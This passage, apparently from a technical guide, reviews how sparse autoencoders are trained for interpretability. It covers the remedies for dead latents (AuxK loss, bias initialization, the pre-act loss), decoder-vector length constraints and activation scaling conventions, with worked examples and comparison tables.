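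In a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents, k = 32, and inputs of length 1 spread evenly over 512 dimensions, TopK selects the 32 latents whose encoder directions have the largest dot products with the input, about 0.14 or more. If the decoder is initialized independently of the encoder, the decoder vectors of those latents have dot products with the input of around ±0.04. If the decoder is initialized as the encoder's transpose, all 32 dot products are about 0.14 or more, so every selected latent moves the reconstruction towards the input from the first step.

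The encoder and decoder start with matching directions but can diverge during training, unlike the tied weights that Cunningham and colleagues used. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe made the same change at about the same time. On GPT-2 small, with about 131,000 latents, starting with matched directions substantially improved reconstruction. Gao and colleagues also scaled the encoder at initialization so that the first reconstructions had the same magnitude as the inputs. This made no difference when the directions matched and slightly hurt when they did not.

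### The AuxK loss

AuxK keeps the main idea of ghost gradients but uses the dead latents' own pre-activations instead of an exponential. On each input, the training code takes the k_aux dead latents with the highest pre-activations zᵢ and uses them to reconstruct the error e:

e = x − x̂

ê = Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the chosen dead latents

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

Gao and colleagues typically set α to 1/32 and count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. They choose k_aux as a power of two near half the activation width, which gave 512 for GPT-2 small.

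Suppose the residual e is (1, 0), and a dead latent has a decoder vector of (0.8, 0.6) and a pre-activation of 0.5, too low to rank in the top k. AuxK multiplies the two to get an output of (0.4, 0.3), which leaves an error of (0.6, −0.3). A training step raises the pre-activation and turns the decoder vector towards e. For this decoder vector, the loss is lowest at a pre-activation of 0.8, so AuxK trains the latent towards a strength that helps reconstruct the residual. Ghost gradients didn't train the latent towards a particular strength, because they always rescaled its output to half the length of the residual.

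The loss takes little extra compute because the encoder has already computed every pre-activation. At large scale, the loss was very occasionally an invalid number, and the team set it to zero for those steps.

The normalization of the AuxK loss is easy to get wrong in a reimplementation. OpenAI's team divides the main error by a single constant fixed at the start of training, but divides the AuxK error by a separate constant for each token because that error shrinks during training. If the SAE's normalized MSE is 0.2, using the single constant for both makes the AuxK term roughly five times weaker, so an α of 1/32 acts more like 1/160.

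The printed formula also leaves unclear whether a ReLU applies to the dead latents' values. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses only the positive parts. In that version, a latent that is negative on every input gets no gradient from AuxK, so the loss can't revive latents that a large mean offset keeps below zero.

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) trains SAEs on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. Its printed formula adds the pre-encoder bias to ê, a mistake some people also made with ghost gradients. The formula alone doesn't show whether the code makes the same mistake.

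### How much the two remedies help

Gao and colleagues tested two remedies for dead latents, an initialization scheme and an auxiliary loss, in GPT-2 small SAEs with 2 million latents and k = 32. Up to 90% of latents were dead without either remedy. When they used one or both, the number of dead latents generally fell during training after an early spike. They credit the improvement mostly to the combination and show the separate effects only in a plot. Their SAEs also lacked the separate cluster of ultralow-density latents that Bricken and colleagues had seen.

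OpenAI's largest SAE, trained on GPT-4, had 16 million latents, of which 7% were dead and about 15 million were alive. OpenAI contrasts this with Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Both groups used the same cut-off for dead latents.

This contrast doesn't isolate the effect of AuxK or the matched initialization, because the two SAEs had different activation functions and were trained on activations from different language models. OpenAI's appendix has a better comparison. The ReLU baselines there generally had as few dead latents as the TopK SAEs, or fewer, although they relied on resampling (for GPT-2) or a gradual increase in λ (for GPT-4). The results therefore show that many latents die in a very wide SAE when nothing is done to prevent it, but not that AuxK keeps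 more of them alive than the alternatives.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports a similar result for SAEs trained on the language model Qwen3-8B without the auxiliary loss. After 50 million tokens, 61% of latents were dead at layer 9, 83% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. In the paper's main runs, which kept the loss, about 0% were dead. The two sets of runs may differ in other settings, and 50 million tokens gives latents little time to recover.

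The same experiment shows how the auxiliary loss can hide differences between designs. Without the loss, scoring latents by cosine similarity instead of dot product, with a separate adjustment for each latent, reduced the share of dead latents at layer 27 from 78% to 28%. With the loss, both designs had almost no dead latents.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, report numbers for AuxK alone. They trained TopK SAEs with 9,216 latents on embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) from a Gemini model, to help explain medical search results. All their SAEs had the matched start and a pre-encoder bias at the geometric median.

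| Active latents (k) | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,713 ± 156 (29%) | 38 ± 116 (0.4%) |
| 128 | 1,296 ± 148 (14%) | 184 ± 153 (2%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from three seeds. At k = 64 with AuxK, the margin of error (116) is three times the mean (38), so results must have varied a lot between seeds, but the drop is far too large to be noise. The matched start was clearly not enough by itself on these embeddings. Each configuration was chosen for its search performance, so other settings may have changed along with the loss.

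The revived latents didn't improve search quality, which stayed about the same on the dataset used for training. On five other datasets, each tested at two values of k, it was lower in three of the ten comparisons and about the same in the rest. The score on one medical dataset fell from 39.6 to 33.1.

### Anthropic's bias initialization

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe is for JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent fires only above its own learned threshold. It still initializes the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, scaled by n/m, where n is the width of the input and m is the number of latents. For networks that predict one set of activations from another, the recipe initializes the encoder and decoder independently because they work in different spaces.

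The starting encoder bias is new. The training code runs a sample of data through the encoder and picks a bias for each latent that makes it fire on 10,000/m of the inputs, where m is the number of latents. With a million latents, each one starts by firing on 1% of inputs. About 10,000 latents are active on each input at first, and a sparsity penalty that grows during training reduces that number. The rule can't work for SAEs with fewer than 10,000 latents, since no latent can fire on more than 100% of inputs.

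Anthropic says only that it thinks this initialization is important for avoiding dead latents. The analysis by Simon and colleagues suggests that it helps because a bias chosen separately for each latent cancels the shift caused by a large mean activation, so no latents start dead, however large the mean is.

### The pre-activation loss

Anthropic also adds a term that it calls the pre-act loss and describes as "extremely helpful in reducing dead features". In the notation used here, with θᵢ for the threshold of latent i, the printed version is:

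λ_P Σ ReLU(θᵢ − fᵢ) ‖dᵢ‖

The loss pushes up the pre-activation of any latent that is off. Its coefficient, λ_P, is only 0.000003, but a rare latent gets this push on almost every input. For a decoder vector of length 1, a latent that fires once in 1,000 inputs gets a total push of about 0.003 between firings, while one that fires once in a million gets about 3. The loss therefore has little effect on ordinary latents and acts mostly on those that almost never fire.

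For a completely dead latent, the loss's small coefficient doesn't matter much, because Adam largely cancels it. At Anthropic's suggested learning rate of 0.0002, the bias alone rises by about 1 over 5,000 steps. Unlike AuxK, this loss doesn't depend on the SAE's reconstruction error. It only gets the latent firing again, and the latent then has to become useful through ordinary training.

### Three problems in the published recipe

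Anthropic first published the decoder's starting range as ±1/n and later corrected it to ±1/√n. With n = 4,096 activation dimensions, the wrong range is 64 times too small, so a decoder vector starts with a length of about 0.009 instead of 0.58. The encoder starts as a copy of the decoder, so its weights are also too small. Code with this mistake runs without an error. But each Adam step moves a weight by around 0.0002, and the largest starting weight would be 0.00024, so the first few updates would overwrite the random starting directions.

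The pre-act loss, as printed, uses fᵢ, the latent's activation after the threshold. When the latent is off, both fᵢ and the printed derivative with respect to the pre-activation are zero. The encoder and its bias therefore get no gradient from the loss, which is the problem it was supposed to solve. As printed, the loss could only lower the threshold and shorten the decoder vector. That might still revive a latent whose pre-activations are positive but below the threshold, but not one whose pre-activations are always negative, because the threshold is always positive.

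The intended formula almost certainly uses the pre-activation instead of fᵢ, which would fit the name of the loss and Anthropic's comment that the loss provides a gradient whenever a latent is inactive. The text also says that the approximate gradient at the jump reaches all of the model's parameters, which is inconsistent with the printed derivative.

**The starting threshold.** The recipe defines t as the logarithm of the threshold and initializes t to 0.1. Read literally, this means the threshold starts at e^0.1, or about 1.1. If 0.1 was meant to be the threshold itself, the starting value is 11 times lower. The printed derivative adds to the confusion because it is taken with respect to the threshold, while the derivative with respect to t would have another factor of exp(t).

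A rough calculation favours 0.1 as the threshold. If the inputs are spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions and the SAE has 131,072 latents, about 10,000 latents fire on each input at first, each just above its threshold. With a threshold of 1.1, the first reconstructions overshoot the input about threefold, and their squared error is nearly five times what the SAE would get by outputting zeros. With a threshold of 0.1, the squared error is about half what it would get by outputting zeros. Training might recover from either start, but a reader who has trouble with the recipe should try both.

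Anthropic says that it hasn't extensively ablated its decisions, and it doesn't report how many latents die with and without either remedy. Both remedies are plausible in theory, and the bias initialization addresses a cause of dead latents that other researchers have since measured. But no published work compares this recipe with AuxK.

### When very few latents are active

Auxiliary losses work less well when L0 is low. For the GraphCast SAEs, MacMillan and Ouellette used AuxK with k from 16 to 256 and between 2,048 and 16,384 latents. The sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially when they were wide, and some never got 90% of their latents alive. MacMillan and Ouellette trained on each activation only once, so more data might have helped.

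The dead latents that *SynthSAEBench* found at an L0 of 15 fit the same pattern. They appeared in BatchTopK SAEs, which select the largest values across a batch so that the number of active latents can vary between inputs. Matryoshka SAEs had more dead latents. In these SAEs, each nested group of latents (here the first 128, 512, 2,048 and all 4,096) has to reconstruct the input on its own.

The target of the auxiliary loss was part of the problem. Suppose the first 128 latents leave 60% of the variance unexplained and the full SAE leaves 20%. Ordinary AuxK trains a dead latent among the first 128 on the 20% that the full SAE misses, although the first 128 also fail to explain another 40%. *SynthSAEBench* replaces this with a separate loss for each group, which trains the group's dead latents on the error that remains once that group is included. This gave fewer dead latents and better SAEs,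 mostly at low L0, but some dead latents remained.

The paper attributes the poor scores of Matryoshka SAEs at low L0 to dead latents rather than to the design. If so, comparisons between Matryoshka and other SAEs at low L0 partly measure how well the auxiliary loss suits each one.

Two other designs had no dead latents in these tests, even without an auxiliary loss. One was the standard L1 SAE, provided λ increased gradually at the start. The other was the Matching Pursuit SAE, which has no encoder and picks latents one at a time by how well they match the part of the input not yet reconstructed. Matching Pursuit reconstructed the data best but was poor at recovering the true features, so a low dead count is weak evidence that the live latents are good.

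*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies a similar loss earlier, to latents that fire too rarely but haven't yet died.

### Changing the optimizer

Some practitioners report fixing dead latents by replacing Adam with Muon or Signum. Muon rescales each matrix of averaged gradients so that its main directions all get updates of similar size. Signum uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount. Another reported remedy is to start a TopK SAE with a large k and steadily reduce it, which gives more latents a chance to be selected early in training. These reports are informal and don't include controlled comparisons.

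Neither optimizer can directly revive a latent whose averaged gradient is exactly zero, because Muon turns a row of zeros into a row of zeros and the sign of zero is zero. If they help, they probably either keep latents from dying or revive them indirectly by changing shared parameters such as the pre-encoder bias.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that Muon sometimes converged up to five times faster than Adam, but that result concerns training speed in a different kind of autoencoder. Wang and colleagues still provide the clearest figures on optimizers and dead latents, using SparseAdam, but their recipe also changed the initialization.

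Adam's settings may also matter. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens and found that they had to make ε, the constant that prevents division by zero, much smaller than usual. Averaging over such a large batch makes the gradients tiny, especially for a latent that fires on only one input in the batch. If that input gives a weight a gradient of 0.004, the average is about 0.00000003. If the latent hadn't fired for a long time before that, the weight's first update would be about seven times smaller with PyTorch's default ε than with the value Gao and colleagues used. It isn't clear which value is better for rare latents, since large updates after a long gap may kill them.

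Results can also vary a lot between seeds. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* trained one Adam-based variant with three seeds on synthetic data. Two runs had no dead latents. The third had 291 out of 4,096 and matched the true features less well, with an average similarity of 0.58 against 0.70 for the others. With only one seed, a researcher's conclusion about whether the method prevents dead latents would have depended on which seed they ran.

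### Constants that papers copy

Gao and colleagues say that training generally isn't very sensitive to α or k_aux, but they don't publish the tests behind this. Later papers have often kept their values anyway. For example, MacMillan and Ouellette used an α of 1/32 and a k_aux of 512 for their SAEs on GraphCast. GraphCast's activations have 512 dimensions, so Gao and colleagues' rule of half the width would have given a k_aux of 256. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that other values might suit their sparsest SAEs better.

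Other papers have changed the constants without apparent harm. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an α of 0.1, about three times OpenAI's value. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) typically sets k_aux to twice k, and counts a latent as dead only after a full pass through the data. Its autoencoders had dead latents only at k = 16, and all of those latents had recovered by the end of training. These results fit the claim that the constants don't matter much, although none of these papers varied them while holding everything else fixed.

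When fewer than k_aux latents are dead, *SynthSAEBench* scales the auxiliary loss in proportion to the number of dead latents, so that a few dead latents don't receive the full loss. Rajamanoharan had fixed ghost gradients in much the same way.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, from November 2026, also scales the AuxK loss by the number of dead latents and keeps the α of 1/32. No run had more than 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at its recorded checkpoints. The loss was inactive at all but the last two of those checkpoints because there were no dead latents to revive. It may have been active between checkpoints, but in an SAE like this one, AuxK is mostly a precaution that takes little compute.

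## The length of decoder vectors

An SAE trained with an L1 penalty needs some control over the length of its decoder vectors. A latent that fires at 4 with a decoder vector of length 1 adds the same vector to the output as a latent that fires at 0.4 with one of length 10 in the same direction, but the longer decoder vector cuts the penalty from 4λ to 0.4λ.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues fixed every decoder vector at length 1. In April 2024, Anthropic let the lengths vary and changed the penalty so that length no longer affected it. The team believed this was its most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*, but it didn't publish an ablation of this change alone.

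### How the penalty loses its force

Dividing a latent's encoder vector and encoder bias by any number c above zero, and multiplying its decoder vector d by c, leaves the SAE's output unchanged. The latent's activation goes from f to f/c, so its contribution to the output is (f/c)(cd), which is still fd. The latent fires on the same inputs as before, so L0 stays the same, but the penalty on its activation is c times smaller. Since c has no upper limit, training could bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without making the SAE any sparser.

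*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) extends the argument to any smooth penalty that is lowest when all activations are zero, and notes that deeper decoders generally have the same loophole. TopK is an exception.

Ordinary gradient descent leads straight into the loophole. Suppose a latent works alone on a feature of strength a, fires at f, and has a decoder vector of length ℓ pointing in the right direction. The loss is (a − fℓ)² + λf, which is lowest when

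fℓ = a − λ/(2ℓ)

Because of this shrinkage, a longer decoder vector always reduces the error, and the penalty can then push the activation down further. A vector of length 10 has the same effect on the output as making λ ten times smaller. L0 would therefore tend to rise gradually during training, even though the researcher never changed λ.

### Fixing the length at 1

Length constraints are older than language-model SAEs. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) describes one in classical sparse coding, where each direction may have a length of at most 1 and the algorithm rescales it to 1 after every update. According to the paper, a few very long directions could otherwise dominate the reconstruction of an image.

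Bricken and colleagues also rescaled every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step at first, but this interfered with Adam. Part of a decoder vector's gradient points along the vector and would only change its length, and the rescaling undoes that change. Adam still includes that part in its running averages. It also adjusts each coordinate separately, so a gradient that would mostly lengthen the vector can end up turning it instead.

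A decoder vector d = (0.8, 0.6) might have the gradient (−4.3, −2.6) on every batch. This gradient is the sum of (−4, −3), which points along d, and (−0.3, 0.4), which is at right angles to it. Training moves against the gradient, so the vector should turn towards (0.3, −0.4), with its first coordinate rising and its second falling. But Adam largely ignores the size of a steady gradient, so it raises both coordinates equally. After the vector is rescaled to unit length, its first coordinate has fallen and its second has risen, so it has turned the wrong way.

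The remedy is to remove the parallel part of the gradient g before Adam uses it:

g′ = g − ((g·d)/(d·d)) d

In the example this leaves (−0.3, 0.4), and Adam then raises the first coordinate and lowers the second, as it should. The gradient regularly has a parallel part during training, because shrinkage leaves an error that longer vectors would reduce. Even so, Bricken and colleagues report only "a small but real reduction in total loss" from the fix, without giving a figure. Real gradients vary a lot between batches, which probably makes the clash milder than in the example.

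The vectors still need to be reset to length 1 afterwards, because a step at right angles to a vector makes it slightly longer. Nanda's replication left out these resets. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and 512 coordinates, 100,000 full-sized steps at right angles would stretch a vector from length 1 to about 1.23. The latent's penalty would then be about 19% smaller for the same output. The vectors of latents that fire often would lengthen the most, because they receive more updates.

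Gao and colleagues use both the projection and the resets, and Stevens recommends both in his 2025 notes. His code for the projection fails in PyTorch because it multiplies two matrices of the same non-square shape. The calculation instead needs one dot product per latent.

### Weighting the penalty by length

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector inside the penalty:

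loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … )

In the opening example, 4 × 1 and 0.4 × 10 now give the same penalty. The proof for any latent takes one line. Rescaling by c turns fᵢ into fᵢ/c and dᵢ into cdᵢ, so the latent's term becomes

(fᵢ/c)‖cdᵢ‖ = fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The reconstruction doesn't change either, so the whole loss is the same for every c, and lengthening the decoder vectors no longer reduces it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues named this penalty "reparameterisation-invariant L1".

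After training, Anthropic converts the SAE to one with decoder vectors of length 1:

- encoder vector: eᵢ′ = ‖dᵢ‖eᵢ
- encoder bias: bᵢ′ = ‖dᵢ‖bᵢ
- decoder vector: dᵢ′ = dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖

The decoder bias stays unchanged. This is the same rescaling with c = 1/‖dᵢ‖, so the predictions and the loss don't change. A latent that fired at 8 with a decoder vector of length 0.5 now fires at 4 with a vector of length 1. The weighted penalty becomes the ordinary L1 penalty because every length is 1. A given value of λ is therefore equivalent in both versions, provided the data and the way of averaging the error are the same.

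The conversion matters when comparing latents by how strongly they fire. Before conversion, a latent firing at 8 with a decoder vector of length 0.1 contributes less to the output than one firing at 2 with a vector of length 1. In a JumpReLU SAE, the conversion must also multiply each latent's threshold by the length of its decoder vector. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ in Anthropic's later pre-act loss serves the same purpose by keeping the loss unchanged when a latent's weights and threshold are rescaled.

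### Why free lengths might train better

Every SAE with free decoder lengths has a unit-length version with the same outputs and the same loss. Freeing the lengths therefore can't lower the best possible loss. It can only make a low loss easier to find. Anthropic doesn't explain why it would. One plausible reason is that Adam's updates no longer conflict with a constraint. Another is that Adam's steps are about the same size whatever a vector's length, so longer vectors turn more slowly.

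Anthropic starts each decoder vector at a length between 0.05 and 1, and suggests 0.1 for most cases. When the encoder is initialized to match the decoder, its vectors start at the same length. Anthropic says it chose these lengths "in an unprincipled way" based on the widths of the input and the SAE, but a rough calculation shows why they have to depend on both. With random directions and zero biases, about half of the m latents fire on a typical input. Their contributions add up to roughly ℓ²m/(2n) times the input, where ℓ is the starting length and n is the input's dimension.

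With 131,072 latents and 512 dimensions, decoder vectors that start at length 0.1 give a first reconstruction about 1.3 times as large as the input, while a starting length of 1 makes it 128 times as large. With a million latents, even a length of 0.1 makes it about 10 times as large. This fits Anthropic's remark that the reconstruction loss at initialization rises with the number of latents.

A unit-length SAE could start with exactly the same outputs if its encoder vectors had length 0.01. The two versions would still train differently. The table shows how far a full-sized Adam step turns each vector at Anthropic's default learning rate of 0.00005, in 512 dimensions:

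| | Decoder length | Encoder length | Decoder turns by | Encoder turns by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free length | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.65° | 0.65° |
| Unit length | 1 | 0.01 | 0.065° | 6.5° |

When the decoder vector's length is free to change, the encoder and decoder vectors turn at the same rate, so they can change direction together. In the unit-length version, the encoder vector turns 100 times as fast as the decoder vector. This could quickly undo the benefit of starting them in matching directions, though nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

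### The evidence for the change

Anthropic reports that very wide SAEs trained with its 2023 setup often had higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical latents, and that the April recipe avoided these problems. But Anthropic changed many other things in that recipe too, so its success doesn't show how much letting the decoder vectors vary in length contributed.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues came closer to a test in their work on JumpReLU. They trained two versions of gated SAEs, an earlier design that separates detecting a feature from estimating its strength, on the language model Gemma 2 9B. One version had unit-length decoder vectors, the ordinary L1 penalty and resampling. The other had decoder vectors that started at length 0.1 and could change length, and it used the weighted penalty without resampling. In both versions, the encoder and decoder directions matched at the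 start and λ increased gradually, so those parts of Anthropic's recipe can't explain a difference between them.

The two versions had similar trade-off curves and differed mainly in dead latents. In the unit-length version, around 40% of latents were dead at layer 20 despite resampling, while the version with free lengths no longer needed resampling to avoid dead latents. This suggests that free lengths help more with keeping latents alive than with improving reconstruction. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, though, because the free-length version also let gated SAEs' auxiliary loss update the decoder, which the unit-length version prevented.

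For JumpReLU SAEs, the same team later found that removing the unit-length constraint left the trade-off curves unchanged. Those SAEs penalize L0 directly, and rescaling a latent doesn't change whether it fires, so they can't lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors. Length may still affect training, because JumpReLU's approximate gradient acts only when a pre-activation is within a fixed distance of the threshold, and that distance covers more of a latent's range if its activations are small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say they haven't fully explored the consequences of dropping the constraint.

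### What TopK SAEs need

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty that longer decoder vectors could lower, so Gao and colleagues describe unit length as optional for them. But they found that the constraint slightly improved reconstruction on GPT-2 small, with about 131,000 latents and k = 32, and they used it in all their TopK experiments.

They don't explain the improvement, but part of the reason may be that TopK ranks latents by pre-activation. Suppose k is 1 and an input contains two features at right angles, with strengths 1 and 3. Latent A represents the weaker feature with a pre-activation of 5 and a decoder vector of length 0.2. Latent B represents the stronger one with a pre-activation of 3 and a decoder vector of length 1. TopK selects A, because 5 is greater than 3, and leaves a squared error of 9. Selecting B would leave a squared error of 1. If both vectors had unit length, pre-activations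 of 1 and 3 would give the same contributions, and TopK would select B.

Rescaling a TopK SAE's decoder vectors to unit length after training can change its outputs, because it can change which latents rank highest. To avoid this, the ranking has to account for decoder length from the start. OpenMOSS's open-source SAE training library has a setting that does this by multiplying each pre-activation by its decoder length before selecting the active latents. SAELens added decoder rescaling during training for TopK SAEs in October 2025, according to its *Releases* (2025).

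### Current practice

Both solutions remain in use, but unit length is the more common choice among these examples:

| Recipe or guide | Type of SAE | Decoder length in training |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | TopK | Fixed at 1, with gradient projection |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | ReLU baselines on GPT-4 | Free, with the weighted penalty |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024 | JumpReLU | Fixed at 1 |
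| SAEBench defaults, 2025 | Several | Fixed at 1 |
| Stevens, 2025 | Mainly TopK variants | Fixed at 1, with gradient projection |

Newer designs also use the 2023 solution. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes rescaling the decoder vectors at every step and adjusting the gradients to match, although its method enforces sparsity with a hard constraint instead of a tuned penalty.

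The original loophole now matters mainly for older SAEs and for baselines. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* labels L1 and plain TopK SAEs as legacy designs and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU. BatchTopK ranks latents against each other, so decoder length can still affect which ones it selects.

Decoder length can also change the effect of other settings. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) add a penalty on the squared size of the encoder and decoder weights. If every decoder vector has length 1, the decoder's share of this penalty is constant, so only the encoder is affected. In their unit-length TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, with k = 40, the penalty reduced the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. They count a latent as live if its encoder and decoder vectors still point in broadly similar directions. With free lengths,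 the penalty would also shrink the decoder, so its strength would need retuning.

Jedryszek and Crook also trained SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to see how often different random seeds produced similar latents. Without a weight penalty, 3.6% of decoder vectors had a close match in an SAE trained from another seed. With unit-length vectors and a matched start, 48% did. On a stricter test that also compared the encoder vectors, the shares were 0% and 1.7%. The experiment changed both settings at once, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the length constraint.

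## Centring and scaling the activations before training

Longer activations weaken the L1 penalty, as longer decoder vectors do, so a published λ is hard to interpret without knowing how long the activations were. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models, and reports that activation lengths can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites.

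### Why the scale matters

Suppose every activation vector becomes s times as long. An SAE can reconstruct the longer vectors equally well if both of its biases also grow by a factor of s. Every latent activation is then s times as large, and so is every error vector. The squared error grows by s², but the L1 penalty grows only by s:

loss = s² × (squared error) + λs × (sum of activations)

= s² × [squared error + (λ/s) × (sum of activations)]

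The s² factor hardly matters, because the scale of the whole loss has little effect on Adam's updates. Inside the brackets, λ has become λ/s, so the same λ gives a sparsity penalty that is weaker by a factor of s relative to the reconstruction error. Multiplying λ by s restores the old balance.

Shrinkage also depends on the scale of the activations. When only one latent is active, its value is λ/2 below the feature's true strength. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 is reconstructed as 1.5, a loss of 25%. If the activations are ten times as long, the feature has strength 20 and is reconstructed as 19.5, a loss of 2.5%. The post *normalizing sparse autoencoders* calls this inconsistency across layers a flaw in the original method and proposes a fix that weakens the link between activation length and L0.

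A direct L0 penalty depends even more on scale. Multiplying the activations by s multiplies the squared reconstruction error by s² but leaves the number of active latents unchanged, so λ effectively becomes λ/s². Activations ten times as long therefore make the penalty 100 times weaker. The Gemma Scope SAEs use this penalty with JumpReLU, whose bandwidth sets how close a pre-activation must be to the threshold for the approximate gradient to act. The bandwidth is in the same units as the activations, so it also depends on their scale. Lieberum and colleagues rescale their activations so that λ and the bandwidth carry over more reliably between layers and sites.

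TopK SAEs have no λ, but the scale of the activations can still matter because Adam moves the pre-encoder bias by about the same amount per step whatever their size. In theory, the bias's learning rate should therefore grow in proportion to the norm of the activations, but Gao and colleagues found that an extremely wide range of learning rates worked about equally well. The protein models with large mean offsets, described earlier, are an exception.

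### The conventions in use

Bricken and colleagues mention no scaling step in their description of the 2023 setup. In April 2024, Anthropic began multiplying the whole dataset by one constant, chosen to make the average vector length √n, where n is the number of dimensions. A typical coordinate is then around 1 in size, regardless of the model's width. This was meant to make λ comparable across transformers of different sizes. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe keeps the same rule.

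Gemma Scope also uses one constant per SAE, but sets the average *squared* length to 1. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) does the same, estimating the constant in a short calibration pass before training.

Gao and colleagues rescale each token's activation vector separately. They subtract the mean of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate, then divide the vector by its length. *ScopeSAE* (2026) divides by the standard deviation of the coordinates instead, which gives every vector a length of √n, where n is the number of coordinates. Its single SAE trains on activations from many layers, so the vectors' original lengths vary a lot within its training data.

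SAELens leaves the choice to the user. Its guide recommends the setting "expected_average_only_in" to match Anthropic's scaling.

| Recipe | Fixed or learned vector subtracted before encoding | Scaling | Length for n = 768 | Keeps length differences between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Pre-encoder bias | None | Whatever the model produces | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | None | One constant | 27.7 on average | Yes |
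| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-encoder bias, after removing each token's coordinate mean | Each token by its own length | Exactly 1 | No |
| Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-encoder bias | One constant | Root mean square of 1 | Yes |
| SAELens, Anthropic-style setting | Pre-encoder bias, optional | One constant | 27.7 on average | Yes |
| *ScopeSAE*, 2026 | Not specified, after removing each token's coordinate mean | Each token by its own standard deviation | 27.7 | No |

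GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so they are √768, or about 27.7, times as long under Anthropic's convention as under OpenAI's. The same relative error therefore gives a squared error about 768 times as large. Anthropic's default λ of 5 corresponds to about 5/27.7, or 0.18, for vectors of length 1.

The two groups' values still don't match after this conversion. For their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.0017 to 0.017, all at least ten times smaller than 0.18. Scale explains only part of the difference between the published values, and the printed formulas don't explain the rest.

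OpenAI's paper also describes its inputs in two ways. According to the main text, the team subtracts the mean of each activation vector's coordinates and scales the vector to length 1. According to an appendix, the SAEs train on activations taken directly after the layernorm, a transformer step that subtracts the same mean and divides by the standard deviation. In GPT-2 small, a layernorm without its learned weights produces vectors of length 27.7. The two descriptions agree if the team also scaled the layernorm's output to length 1, but a reader who followed only the appendix would use inputs 27.7 times too long.

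Thresholds and bandwidths need converting too. Gemma Scope uses 0.001 for both the initial JumpReLU thresholds and the bandwidth. With 1,024 dimensions, as in SAELens' example, each would become 0.032 under Anthropic's scaling. The guide's example of Google DeepMind's method uses Anthropic's scaling but sets both to 0.01, about a third of the converted value. If L0 isn't falling by the end of training, the guide suggests raising the bandwidth and possibly the threshold, which would bring them closer to the converted values.

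### One constant or one per token

Scaling every activation vector by a single constant preserves the relative differences in length between them. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's vector is more than ten times as long as the others. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens. If the first token's vector is exactly ten times as long as the other 63, and the SAE's error is the same fraction of each vector's length, the first token contributes 61% of the squared error, compared with 1.6% after per-token scaling.

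Tokens with long activation vectors also affect the choice of scaling constant. In the same passage, the root mean square length is 1.4 times the average length, so scaling the root mean square to 1 leaves ordinary tokens 1.4 times shorter than scaling the average to 1. Gemma Scope reduces this problem by leaving out padding and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

Gao and colleagues argue that per-token scaling matches how the model uses the residual stream, because each layer normalizes the stream before reading it. But length still has an effect, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalized stream, and the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. The long activations at first tokens also have a function, since attention heads can put their weight on these tokens when no other token is relevant. Gao and colleagues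 found that replacing first-token activations with SAE reconstructions worsened the model's predictions more than replacing those of other tokens, although the normalized reconstruction error was lower.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared several kinds of preprocessing directly. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of four models with 64 active latents, undid the preprocessing after reconstruction, and measured the language model's loss with the SAE in place (lower is better):

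| Model | Subtract dataset mean only | Also remove each token's coordinate mean and scale to length 1 | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.114 | 4.129 | 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.196 | 3.201 | 3.202 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.042 | 3.038 | 3.041 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.505 | 2.656 | 2.465 |

The choice of scaling hardly mattered for three of the models, but per-token scaling was clearly worse on Qwen. A likely reason is that some of Qwen's tokens have extremely long activation vectors. A small relative error on such a vector becomes a large absolute error when its original length is restored, and training on vectors of length 1 doesn't make an SAE especially accurate on these tokens. The results are averages over only three seeds. They also don't show how scaling interacts with λ, because TopK SAEs don't use it.

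### Two different means

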